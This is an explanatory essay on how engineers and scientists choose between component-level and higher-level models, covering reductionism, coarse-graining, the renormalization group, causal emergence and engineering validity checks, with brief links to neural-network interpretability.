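# Component-level or higher-level models: how engineers choose, and what this means for studying neural networks

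## What does it mean to model a system at a lower or a higher level?

A model of a system is a simplified description that people use to predict, explain or change what the system does. Most complex systems allow several. A component-level model describes the parts of a system and the laws they obey, while a higher-level model uses fewer variables that summarise many parts. For example, an engineer can describe the air in a tyre as colliding molecules or by its pressure, volume and temperature. Scientists call reasoning from component-level models reductionist, and they call replacing many detailed variables with a few summaries coarse-graining. Engineers in different fields settle on different levels, for reasons partly physical and partly practical. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face the same choice with much less experience.

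### Adding 4 and 3, from electric fields to a line of code

Electrical engineers model the same device at several levels. *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, an essay on how models at different levels correspond to each other, lists the main levels in order, from electric fields up to software. A processor that adds 4 and 3 can be described at each level.

In the field description, the processor is a patch of metal and treated silicon. The model gives the strength of the electric and magnetic fields at every point and instant, and the charge that moves in response. This is the most detailed model that electrical engineers normally use, though it treats the silicon as a smooth material rather than as individual atoms. The numbers 4 and 3 appear only as a pattern of charge, which a reader would need to know how to decode.

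The circuit description replaces the fields with separate wires and circuit elements. Each wire has a single voltage along its length, and each element, such as a transistor, has a rule that relates the voltage across it to the current through it. The model includes how the voltages and currents change over time, so an engineer can work out how much power the addition uses and how long it takes. It leaves out the shape of the field in and around each wire, so it also leaves out any disturbance one wire causes in its neighbour, unless the engineer adds an element to represent it.

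Engineers build a logic-gate model by sorting every voltage into "high" or "low", writing these as 1 and 0, and treating small groups of transistors as units with a fixed rule. An AND gate gives 1 when both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate gives 1 when exactly one of them is. To add 4 and 3, which are 100 and 011 in binary, the adder works through the columns from the right. In each column an XOR gate produces the digit of the sum, an AND gate produces the carry, and further gates bring in any carry from the column before. Every column here holds one 1 and one 0, so every XOR gate gives 1, every AND gate gives 0, nothing carries, and the output is 111, which is 7. This model keeps the wiring between gates and the pattern of 1s and 0s. It drops the exact voltages, the heat and usually the continuous passage of time. When it drops continuous time, gates respond instantly and a clock marks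 when storage units record the result. An engineer who had only this model could not tell that a clock was running too fast for the voltages to settle.

The arithmetic description treats the whole block of gates as one operation on two numbers. It leaves out the gates, so two chips with quite different adders look identical. A careful engineer also includes the adder's width, because without it the description is wrong for sums that don't fit. An adder with eight binary digits adds 4 and 3 correctly, but it has no room for the ninth digit needed to represent 300, so it gives 44 when it adds 200 and 100.

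At the highest level, a programmer types `4 + 3` in Python and gets 7. The code leaves out the make of the processor and the machine instructions that carry out the sum. It even leaves out the numbers' width in bits, because Python gives whole numbers as much room as they need. It still shows how the addition fits into the program, such as where the two numbers came from and what happens to the result.

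"Component-level" and "higher-level" are thus comparative terms. The circuit is a higher-level model of the fields and a component-level model of the gates.

Which of these models is useful depends on what someone wants to know. Smith and Vul (2014), in *Reductionism and Practicality*, illustrate this with a phone's autocorrect. To predict which word the phone will substitute, one needs its dictionary and its measure of how far apart two strings of letters are, and to predict how fast, one needs the search algorithm. The circuit layout shows which functions would fail if somebody cut a connection, and the battery's chemistry helps explain why spell-checking drains more power in cold weather. They argue that one could work out the dictionary from the circuitry in theory but not in practice, and that one couldn't describe the battery in terms of the dictionary at all. A phone is an easy case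 because people know how it works at every level. Smith and Vul concede, when discussing human memory, that nobody has such knowledge of the brain.

### What "reductionism" claims

Arguments about the right level often turn into arguments about reductionism, a word with several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes three. Ontological reduction is the claim that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. Epistemic reduction is the claim that knowledge about a higher level reduces to knowledge about a lower one, either because scientists can deduce the higher-level theory from the lower-level one or because they can explain higher-level features by lower-level ones. Methodological reduction is the advice to study a system at the lowest possible level.

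The adder illustrates the difference between these claims. Few people would dispute that the chip consists of silicon, metal and moving charge, or that its ability to add follows from the physics of its transistors and how they are connected. But hardly anyone would conclude that a programmer should find bugs by measuring voltages. In biology, too, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ontological claim as the default view and the methodological one as controversial, and says that one kind of reduction does not straightforwardly entail another. Some critics argue that researchers who work only from the parts will systematically overlook important features.

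The physicist Philip Anderson made the best-known argument against inferring how to study a system from what it is made of. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) fully accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws. But he denies what he calls the constructionist hypothesis, the idea that someone who knows those laws could start from them and "reconstruct the universe". He argues that large collections of particles behave in ways nobody would predict by extrapolating from a few particles, and that understanding them takes new concepts and as much creativity as finding the laws did.

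His simplest case is the ammonia molecule. Chemists draw it as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms and the electric charge spread unevenly between them. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the triangle to the other side, which it does about 30 billion times a second. The only states of the molecule that do not change with time are equal mixtures of the pyramid and its mirror image, and in those mixtures the uneven charge cancels out. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy as ammonia, flips at a tenth of the rate, and nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride flipping. A sugar molecule of some 40 atoms, made by a living thing, never flips, so it keeps its handedness. The laws are the same for all these molecules and symmetrical between left and right, but a chemist describing the sugar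 has to set that symmetry aside. Physicists call this a broken symmetry.

Anderson then challenges the reader to predict the flipping of ammonia from quantum mechanics without first picturing the molecule as a pyramid, a shape that none of its unchanging states has. That picture came from chemistry. He gives a similar example from atomic nuclei, which physicists long treated as featureless balls. They came to see that a nucleus can be shaped like a football or a plate by borrowing the idea of shape from everyday objects, without needing a new law. Shape has a strict meaning only for a body of very many particles. Physicists also took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold materials, after they had every law they needed.

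So the laws governing a system's parts can determine what it does without giving anyone a practical way to work it out. Someone who works upward from the parts has to solve an enormous problem and know what to look for in the solution. These few cases all come from physics, and they show that working upward is hard more than that it is impossible, since physicists did eventually explain superconductivity from the behaviour of electrons. Computers are also far faster than any available in 1972, but at any speed, a simulation that reproduces a behaviour does not by itself identify the few variables that describe it.

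Although Anderson thought it nearly impossible to build up from the parts to the whole, he still thought that analyzing the whole into its parts could be fruitful "in all kinds of ways". His example was the reduction of genetics to biochemistry.

Philosophers still disagree about whether higher-level laws follow from lower-level ones. Morrison contrasts Anderson with the physicist Steven Weinberg, whose reductionism assumes that relatively few laws give all the information needed about both the constituents and the systems they make up. Franklin (2021), in *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, agrees that working upward from the smallest parts often fails as a method, but holds that details at smaller scales can explain why the higher-level models succeed, and even why the attempt to build them from the bottom fails. His opponents, among them the philosophers Robert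 Batterman and Julia Bursten, point to models of materials that combine several scales and doubt that such explanations are available. The dispute matters less for choosing a model than it seems to, because both sides reject the rule that one should always start from the parts.

### Size, detail and the kind of question

"Level", like "reductionism", is ambiguous. Craver (2015) warns in *Levels* that the metaphor means different things in different contexts, which makes it easy to equivocate. For choosing between models, the meanings to distinguish are size, amount of detail and the kind of question asked.

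Levels of size rank things by how large they are or how fast they change. A neuroscientist can study the proteins at a junction between two nerve cells, at scales of nanometres to micrometres, or the spread of activity across the cortex, at millimetres to centimetres. Size does not always sort things into neat layers. In an example Franklin takes from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, an oak is about 100 times taller than a squirrel, but a model of how oak woods spread must include both because squirrels carry the acorns.

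A component-level model describes a system in more detail than a higher-level model does, even when both describe the same object. In the processor, the gates and the arithmetic operation occupy the same silicon, but a description of the arithmetic gives less detail. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a command that sorts a list. The result is the same whichever sorting procedure the command uses, so the user can leave the procedure out. A model with less detail often covers a larger object too.

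The standard scheme for treating levels as kinds of question comes from David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022), a philosophical review of such schemes, explains his three levels using his own example, a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. It adds, because a shop has to total a customer's purchases. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine represents numbers, for instance in Arabic or Roman numerals, and the steps it uses to combine them. The implementation level covers the physical machinery, such as gears or transistors. Many algorithms can perform the same addition and many materials can run the same algorithm, so an answer at one level only loosely limits the answers at the next. Marr had little hope that studying only nerve cells would explain vision, and compared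 it to trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

Marr's scheme fits machines such as cash registers very well, which may be a weakness, because brains were not built the way machines are. Engineers work in roughly the order of his three levels, from the task to the algorithm to the hardware. Brains evolved without a specification and may have no clean division between algorithm and hardware. According to *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, Marr explained all three levels with machines before he mentioned a brain, and did not comment on the change of subject. Levenstein and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a single hierarchy of levels, and report that neuroscientists have not agreed on which levels are relevant or even on what defines a level.

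### Neural networks and the choice of a level

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which it passes on to other units. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number called the loss, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss, and repeats this many times. The loss is a higher-level variable because it depends on all the weights together. After training, the weights normally stay the same, while the activations change with every input. A network can learn to add 4 and 3 through training, although nobody designed an adder into it. Its developers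 have a complete component-level model in the sense that they can read every weight exactly, but they cannot tell from the list of weights what procedure the network uses to add. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such procedures and so explain a trained network by the computations its internal parts perform.

Levenstein and colleagues write that neuroscientists commonly choose either the lowest level that experiments can support or the highest level that still accounts for the behaviour. A few summaries can predict about as well as the full set of parts when the details average out, as the motions of single molecules do in the pressure of a gas. A simpler description also holds when people build the system to fit it, as chip designers do, but brains and trained networks come with no such guarantee. A summary that predicts an undisturbed system can fail once somebody alters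 a part that it leaves out, so a modeller who plans to change the system may need more detail. But detailed models take more computing time and need more measurements to set their constants. A modeller can accept a much rougher model when an error would mean retyping a word than when it would bring down a bridge.

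## When can lower-level detail be ignored?

A higher-level model works only if the detail it leaves out has little effect on what the modeller wants to predict. Two random walks show how this can happen. In both, a walker starts at 0 on a number line and follows a random rule at each step. Under rule A, the walker moves one unit left or right, each with probability 1/2. Under rule B, the walker stays put with probability 3/4 or moves two units left or right, each with probability 1/8.

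Over one step the rules are easy to tell apart, because a walker following rule A always leaves 0 and a walker following rule B usually stays there. But both rules have a mean move of 0 and a variance, or average squared distance from the mean, of 1. Every move under rule A has a squared length of 1, while a quarter of the moves under rule B have a squared length of 4 and the rest have length 0. The rules differ in the average fourth power of the move, which is 1 under rule A and 4 under rule B. Dividing this number by the square of the variance and subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve, −2 for rule A and +1 for rule B.

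As independent steps add up, the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps and the excess kurtosis shrinks in inverse proportion. After 100 steps, both walks have a variance of 100, so the walker is typically about 10 places from the start, and the excess kurtosis is −0.02 under rule A and +0.01 under rule B. The chance of being exactly at 0 is 0% under rule A and 75% under rule B after one step, but 7.96% and 7.99% after 100 steps. Recording only whether the walker was at 0 after 100 steps, an observer would need more than a million runs of each rule to notice the difference.

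The central limit theorem extends this to many other rules. The sum of many independent random quantities approaches a bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and variance, almost regardless of how the individual quantities behave. Jentsch and Lee (2026), in *Hydrodynamics, Renormalization Group, and Universality Classes Far from Equilibrium*, treat this theorem as central to the similarities between physical systems with different parts. The walks also depend on scale separation, a large gap in size or speed between the details and the behaviour of interest. In the walks the gap is between one step and a hundred, and in a gas it is far larger. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, estimates that the temperature of N particles varies randomly by about 1/√N of its value. That is 10% for a hundred particles, but only a few parts in a trillion for the about 10²³ molecules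 in four litres of air.

### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Most models have more constants than these walks, and a modeller needs to know which of them matter. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measure this with the Fisher information matrix, which records how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. The matrix has a row and a column for each parameter. If the model gives an observation x the probability P(x), the entry for parameters i and j is the slope of log P(x) with respect to i times its slope with respect to j, averaged over all possible x, weighted by P(x). Multiplying each entry by the small changes in its two parameters and adding the results gives the squared distance between the old predictions and the new ones. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information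 geometry of multiparameter models*, explain that this distance is in units of standard deviations. Two settings less than about one unit apart are therefore hard to tell apart by experiment.

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters that affects the predictions independently of the other combinations, and its eigenvalue gives the strength of the effect. A combination is called stiff if its eigenvalue is large, so that a small change in it noticeably alters the predictions, and sloppy if its eigenvalue is small, so that even a large change makes little difference. If one eigenvalue is 10 billion times smaller than another, an experimenter needs 10 billion times as much data to measure the combination with the smaller eigenvalue equally well.

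Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, illustrate this with several quantities that decay at unknown rates while the experimenter measures only their total. Suppose there are two, each starting at 1 and decaying at a rate of 1 per hour. After an hour the total is 0.736. Raising one rate to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 gives 0.739, a change of half a percent, but raising both to 1.1 gives 0.666, a change of almost a tenth. The total depends strongly on the sum of the rates, which is called a stiff combination, and only weakly on their difference, which is called sloppy. An experimenter can therefore predict the total quite well without knowing either rate. This holds only while the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations as the data did. If somebody removes the first quantity, the amount left after an hour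 is 0.368 when the rates are equal and 0.407 when the second rate is 0.9, so the sloppy detail now changes the prediction by about a tenth.

Machta and colleagues applied the matrix to particles hopping along a line. Their model has seven parameters: the probabilities of staying put and of moving to each of the three nearest places on either side. Rules A and B are both special cases of it. All the particles start at one place, and the observer later measures how many there are at each place. After one step, the share of particles at each place equals one of the seven parameters, so the observer can measure all seven equally well and the eigenvalues are all the same. As the number of steps grows, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The table shows the effect of taking 100 times as many steps, using the formula Machta and colleagues derive for long walks without drift.

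| What the combination controls | Eigenvalue after 100 times as many steps |
|---|---|
| Rate at which particles appear or vanish | 1,000 times larger |
| Drift, the average movement to one side | 10 times larger |
| Diffusion constant, how fast the particles spread out | 10 times smaller |
| Skew, how lopsided the spread is | 1,000 times smaller |
| Kurtosis, the property that separates rules A and B | 100,000 times smaller |

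The diffusion equation, the standard higher-level model of particles spreading out, has terms for only the first three rows. If the number of particles is fixed and nothing pushes them to one side, only the diffusion constant is left. Machta and colleagues point out that nobody can work out a water molecule's bond angle by measuring diffusion in water, or needs the angle to understand how particles diffuse there. The equation does not supply the value of the diffusion constant, which usually comes from a measurement.

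Machta and colleagues' other example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which every point on a grid has a spin that points up or down. Their model had a 64 by 64 grid and 13 parameters, one for an outside magnetic field and 12 for how strongly each spin tends to align with different nearby spins. They set it at its critical temperature, the border between magnetised and unmagnetised. An observer who sees every spin finds two combinations of parameters with very large eigenvalues and 11 with smaller eigenvalues of roughly similar size. They then let the observer see only half the spins, in a checkerboard pattern, then a quarter, and so on, without changing the model that produced them. The two large eigenvalues, which belong to the outside field and the distance from the critical temperature, hardly shrank, while the others became smaller with each round.

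Neither model is sloppy when observed at the microscopic scale. Machta and colleagues say that models of living cells are likewise sloppy when fitted to collective behaviour, but need not be when experiments measure each parameter separately. So whether a parameter can be ignored depends on what researchers intend to observe.

Sloppiness also occurs outside physics. Transtrum and colleagues report it in 17 models from systems biology, and Machta and colleagues show it in a model of a neural network. But the eigenvalues depend partly on the choice of units, since expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes them without changing any prediction. Transtrum and colleagues therefore also measure how widely a model's predictions can vary in each direction, which does not depend on units, and find a similar hierarchy. Each combination tends to matter less than the one before by a roughly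 constant factor, so there is no natural cutoff between the parameters to keep and those to drop.

### The renormalization group

In the hopping model, the random differences between particles average out at large scales, but this does not happen at a critical point. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (Kadanoff, 2011) describes a fluid close to the temperature at which its liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Patches of higher and lower density grow so large that they scatter light, and the clear fluid turns milky. The patches come in every size from a few molecules upwards, so no single round of averaging can remove them.

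Physicists use the renormalization group to remove lower-level detail in stages. In Kadanoff's illustration, a physicist divides 81 Ising spins into nine blocks of nine and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of its members do. The physicist then works out what couplings between the new spins would reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the old ones, and changes the unit of length so that neighbouring blocks are one unit apart, as neighbouring spins were before. Jentsch and Lee compare this to averaging away everything in a fluid between a millimetre and a centimetre in size, then measuring in centimetres. The new spins form another model of the same kind with different couplings, so the physicist can repeat the procedure.

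Kenneth Wilson completed the method in 1971 by keeping every coupling that the symmetries of the problem allow and following them all through many rounds. The couplings may reach a fixed point, where another round leaves them unchanged. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies certain combinations of couplings by a constant factor. Physicists call a combination relevant if it grows and irrelevant if it shrinks. After ten rounds, a combination that triples each round is about 59,000 times larger, while one that shrinks to a third of its size each round is about 59,000 times smaller.

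Systems that differ only in irrelevant parameter combinations end up at the same fixed point and behave identically at large scales near their critical points. Kadanoff notes that this is true of a magnet whose spins align along one axis and a fluid at its liquid–gas critical point, although one consists of spins and the other of moving molecules. Machta and colleagues show that the relevant combinations are exactly those whose Fisher eigenvalues do not shrink as the observer sees less detail. So even where fluctuations come in all sizes, an observer looking at scales much larger than the parts can ignore most of the parts' details.

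Because so few combinations survive, a physicist can sometimes write down a higher-level model without starting from the parts. In Jentsch and Lee's procedure, the physicist chooses variables that change slowly over long distances, lists the symmetries and conservation laws they obey, writes down every term these allow, and keeps the terms that matter at large scales. For an incompressible fluid, this gives the standard equation of fluid flow with one unknown constant, the viscosity. Physicists then have to measure the viscosity, because the procedure leaves out the molecules that determine it. Jentsch and Lee say that choosing the variables is perhaps the most important step, and that it is hard to give a general recipe for it. Kadanoff says that the block method's approximations often seem accurate, but that it is hard to estimate the size of their errors.

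### Systems made of modules

Averaging helps little when a machine or an organisation has only a few parts, all of them different. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon described another case in which detail can be ignored. He called a system nearly decomposable if it consists of modules whose parts interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the parts of other modules. Each module behaves almost as if the others were absent in the short run, and depends on them only through a summary of their states in the long run.

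Simon's example is a building in which well-insulated walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every half hour, and a difference between two rooms halves every 24 hours. After three hours, less than 2% of the difference between the cubicles remains, but 92% of the difference between the rooms does. From then on, one temperature per room is enough to predict how heat moves through the building. This works even if each room has only two cubicles, because it depends on a gap between fast and slow processes, not on a large number of cubicles. It stops working if there is a hole in the wall between two cubicles in different rooms, because the flow of heat then depends on the temperatures of those cubicles as well as on the room averages.

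McKenzie (2025) argues in *Emergence* that, in many sciences, a key step in understanding a complex system is often to find units of intermediate size that interact only weakly with each other. Whether a system has such units depends on the strength of its connections, which a diagram of its parts may not show.

### When detail still matters

Some systems have no gap between the scale of the details and the scale of interest. The best-known example is turbulence, in which swirls of many sizes affect one another. Even where a gap exists in principle, Jentsch and Lee warn that a flock of animals or a cluster of cells may have too few members for a large-scale theory to apply. They also warn that materials such as glass, whose past affects their behavior for a long time, can violate the usual assumptions.

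Rare events are another problem. Suppose that under rule C the walker has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of jumping 1,000 places, left or right with equal probability, and otherwise stays put. The mean is again 0 and the variance again 1. Yet after 100 steps the chance that the walker has moved at all is about 1 in 10,000, so someone watching might conclude that it never moves. The bell curve that describes rules A and B well is useless here. The excess kurtosis is about a million after one step, and it takes 100 million steps to fall to 0.01.

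In a chaotic system, small details matter because their effects grow. Kadanoff's example is a rule that takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. The gap between two nearby starting values roughly doubles at each step, so a difference of one millionth becomes as large as the whole range after about 20 steps. Rounding the starting value to six decimal places therefore makes the thirtieth result unpredictable. A higher-level model can still predict how often the results will fall in each part of the range over a long run, because these frequencies are the same for almost every starting value.

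Detail also matters when the quantity of interest is microscopic. A walker following rule B is always at an even-numbered place, while a walker following rule A is at an odd-numbered place after every odd number of steps. Observing a walker's exact position after 101 steps is therefore enough to tell which rule it follows, even though the two walks spread out almost identically. Similarly, Machta and colleagues point out that the simplest Ising model, in which only adjacent spins interact, predicts the large-scale behaviour of real magnets near their critical points very well but describes the arrangement of their individual spins poorly.

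### Can a higher-level model tell more than a complete lower-level one?

So far, coarse-graining has only lost information, though sometimes information that nobody needed. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues argue that it can also produce a gain, which they call causal emergence. They measure it using effective information, which *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) defines as follows. An experimenter puts the system into a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely, and lets it take one step. The effective information is the number of bits that the resulting state reveals about the initial state.

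In one example, a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it always returns to state 4. If the experimenter sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, it also ends up in each state a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 2 bits. When the starting state is 1, 2 or 3, which happens three quarters of the time, log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain even if one knows the starting state. The effective information is therefore 2 − 0.75 × 1.58, or 0.81 bits. Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state gives a higher-level system with two states, each of which always leads to itself, so its effective information is 1 bit. On this measure, the higher-level model has 0.19 bits more causal power than the complete lower-level one.

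But the two calculations describe different experiments. Choosing evenly among four states puts the system in the random part three quarters of the time, while choosing evenly between two groups puts it there half the time. If the experimenter keeps the original choices and records the results by group, the result is still 0.81 bits. If the experimenter keeps the four detailed states but chooses state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the lower-level model also gives 1 bit. The whole gain therefore comes from changing how often the experimenter makes each intervention. If those frequencies stay fixed, grouping the states cannot increase the information.

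Hoel accepts that the interventions change and treats this as part of the theory. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he compares a system to a communication channel. The amount of information a channel carries depends on how often the sender uses each signal, and its capacity is the most it can carry under any choice of these frequencies. Hoel argues that a higher-level model can come closer to using a system's full capacity, much as a good code does for a noisy telephone line. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, which the grouped model reaches. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the theory in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* and stood by his criticism after Hoel sent him a response. In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel maintains that the criticism reflects a misunderstanding of the theory.

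The comparison with a channel explains the numbers, but it doesn't show that the lower-level model lacks anything. An experimenter can calculate the capacity from the lower-level probabilities alone, and can use them to choose the better interventions without grouping any states. The higher-level model helps an experimenter decide what to try by showing which differences between interventions don't matter, such as the choice between states 1 and 2. This is a more modest claim than saying that causes are stronger at the higher level.

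Effective information also depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. If the random part had 999 states instead of three, the lower-level figure would fall to about 0.01 bits, even though the system's behaviour between the two groups would be the same. The grouped figure would stay at 1 bit.

Some claims for the theory go further than the measure supports. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, presents thermodynamics as a typical case and says that its laws have a stronger causal effect than the motion of molecules. But under Newton's laws, each state of the molecules leads to exactly one later state and comes from exactly one earlier state. In a simplified version with n states, effective information is therefore already at its maximum, log₂ n bits, and grouping states can only lower it. The claim needs a lower-level model that includes randomness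 or in which several states lead to the same result.

Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). The new version divides a system's causal workings among all the scales that contribute to them, rather than looking for one best scale. A system counts as more complex when its causal workings are spread over more scales. The theory also starts from a definition of causation that Hoel describes as robust to background assumptions. If that is right, the results should depend less on how an experimenter chooses interventions. In *Engineering Emergence* (2025), Jansma and Hoel report that even simple systems have several contributing scales, though only a small fraction of the possible ones. The number of possible scales grows quickly, since four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975. In the revised theory, the probabilities of any grouped model can still be calculated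 from the lower-level probabilities alone.

Whether a grouping makes a usable model is separate from how it scores. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) tests whether the grouped system follows rules of its own, and whether a grouped state can stand in for the detailed states it summarises. Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 passes the first test perfectly, because the next group is certain whichever of the three states the system is in. Grouping states 1 and 4 fails it, because the system stays in that group with probability 1/3 from state 1 and with certainty from state 4, so predicting the next group requires knowing which of the two states the system is in. Causal abstraction similarly tests whether an intervention on the higher-level model has the same result as the matching intervention on the parts.

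## How do engineers check that a simplified physical model is good enough?

To check that the details left out of a simplified model have little enough effect, engineers most often calculate the ratio between an effect the model leaves out and one it includes. This ratio helps them set the model's validity range, the conditions under which its error stays within a stated limit.

### How far a beam sags

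A cantilever is a beam fixed at one end and free at the other, like a diving board. To predict how far it sags under a load at the free end, an engineer could calculate the stress at every point inside it. Simple beam theory is a higher-level model that replaces all those stresses with the shape of one line along the middle of the beam. It assumes that each flat slice across the beam stays flat and at right angles to that line. In this model, the beam can bend by stretching along the top and shortening along the bottom, but its slices can't slide past one another. In a real beam they do slide a little, which engineers call shear, and this adds to the sag.

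Suppose the beam has length L, depth h and width b, and carries a load P. E is the material's stiffness when stretched and G its stiffness in shear. The standard formulas are:

- Bending deflection = PL³/(3EI), where I = bh³/12 for a rectangular section, which gives 4PL³/(Ebh³).
- Shear deflection = 6PL/(5Gbh). The 6/5 is there because shear stress varies across the section, from zero at the top and bottom to 1.5 times its average in the middle.

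Dividing the second by the first gives 0.3 × (E/G) × (h/L)². In a material with the same properties in every direction, E/G equals 2(1 + ν), where ν is Poisson's ratio, a measure of how much the material narrows as it stretches. For steel, ν is about 0.3, so E/G is 2.6 and the ratio is 0.78 (h/L)².

A steel bar 1 m long, 10 cm deep and 5 cm wide is fixed at one end and carries a load of 1,000 newtons at the other, roughly the weight of a heavy adult. Beam theory predicts that the loaded end sags by 0.4 mm. It leaves out the sag caused by shear, which adds 0.003 mm, or 0.8%. If the bar is only 20 cm long, beam theory predicts 0.0032 mm and shear adds 0.0006 mm, or about 20%. An engineer who can tolerate a 5% error can therefore use the theory for steel cantilevers like this one if they are at least four times as long as they are deep. For a 1% error, they need to be about nine times as long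 as they are deep.

These limits don't carry over to other beams. Structural timber is about 16 times stiffer along the grain than in shear, so a timber cantilever ten times as long as it is deep has a shear deflection of nearly 5% of its bending deflection, not 0.8%. The supports matter even more. If a steel beam is clamped at both ends and carries an evenly spread load, the number in front of (h/L)² rises from 0.78 to about 12.5, because the clamps greatly reduce the bending deflection but not the shear deflection. Ignoring shear in a beam ten times as long as it is deep can therefore cause an error of under 1% or over 12%, depending on the supports.

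### Other ratios

The table gives three more ratios with their usual textbook limits. The limits are rules of thumb, and the worked values are rough.

| Simplification | Ratio | Usual limit | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a gas as a continuous fluid | Knudsen number: average distance a molecule travels between collisions, divided by the width of the space | Below 0.01 | Air in a pipe 1 cm wide: 0.000007 | Air in a pore 0.0001 mm wide: 0.7 |
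| Treating a circuit as separate elements joined by wires, each at a single voltage | Size of the circuit divided by the wavelength of the signal | Below 0.1 | A 10 cm board at 1 megahertz: 0.0003 | The same board at 3 gigahertz: 1 |
| Treating a body as having one temperature | Biot number: rate of heat transfer at the surface, times volume over surface area, divided by the body's conductivity | Below 0.1 | A 2 cm copper ball cooling in still air: 0.0001 | A 6 cm potato in boiling water: 20 |

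The Biot number compares two temperature differences. Heat leaving a body travels through it and then crosses its surface, and each stage requires a temperature difference. A Biot number of 0.1 means that the difference inside the body is roughly a tenth of the difference between its surface and the surroundings. The copper ball is almost the same temperature throughout, while the outside of the potato is close to boiling long before the middle is warm.

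The condition on circuits exists because signals take time to travel. At 3 gigahertz, a signal in air completes a cycle in 10 cm, so at any instant the voltage is high in some parts of a 10 cm wire and low in others. Even when a wire is at the usual limit of a tenth of a wavelength, its ends are a tenth of a cycle (36 degrees) apart, and engineers who need more accuracy set a stricter limit. The circuit model of the adder that computed 4 + 3, and the logic gates built on it, depend on this condition.

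Each ratio tests only one simplification. Air in a 1 cm pipe behaves as a continuous fluid, but it becomes turbulent if it flows fast enough, and predicting turbulent flow takes further approximations. To calculate a ratio, an engineer also has to know about the neglected effect and have a formula for its size. The shear formula comes from a more detailed theory of beams, and it doesn't show whether a thin beam might buckle sideways or a heavy load might bend the steel permanently.

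### Matching the evidence to the decision

Whether a 20% error matters depends on what the beam is for. An extra 0.0006 mm of sag wouldn't matter in a shelf bracket, but it would be too much for a mount that has to hold a lens steady to within 0.0001 mm. Several engineering bodies have formal procedures for deciding what evidence a model needs, based on how it will be used.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for medical devices, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40. Verification checks that a model does what its designers specified and solves its equations accurately, and validation compares its results with the real system. The standard calls for credibility in proportion to how much a decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. According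 to *Credibility Is Everything*, from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, the engineer first defines the question, then defines what the model will contribute to the answer compared with other evidence, and then assesses the risk of relying on it.

Suppose a company simulates blood flow through a new heart pump to predict damage to blood cells. If it uses the results to choose which prototype to test in the laboratory, a mistake wastes time and money. If it submits the same results to a regulator in place of a laboratory test, a mistake could injure patients, so the company needs much stronger evidence that the model is accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends this approach. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and, according to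 MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, does not apply to standalone machine-learning models.

NASA uses a similar procedure for spacecraft, which it developed partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) includes a grid for deciding how strictly a project should apply the standard. One axis is the model's influence on the decision, rated from 1 to 5. Influence is "controlling" if the model is the only evidence, and "negligible" if the decision rests mainly on observations of the real system. The other axis is the severity of the consequences of a bad decision, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which includes death, permanent disability and the total loss of equipment.

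If a mission depends on a bracket and a beam formula is the only evidence that the bracket will hold, NASA considers full compliance with its standard clearly appropriate. If engineers have also tested the bracket extensively in its real environment, the formula has negligible influence on the decision, and managers can choose how much of the standard to apply, even though a failure would be just as serious. Engineers can therefore deal with a doubtful model by improving it or by finding other evidence so that the decision depends less on it.

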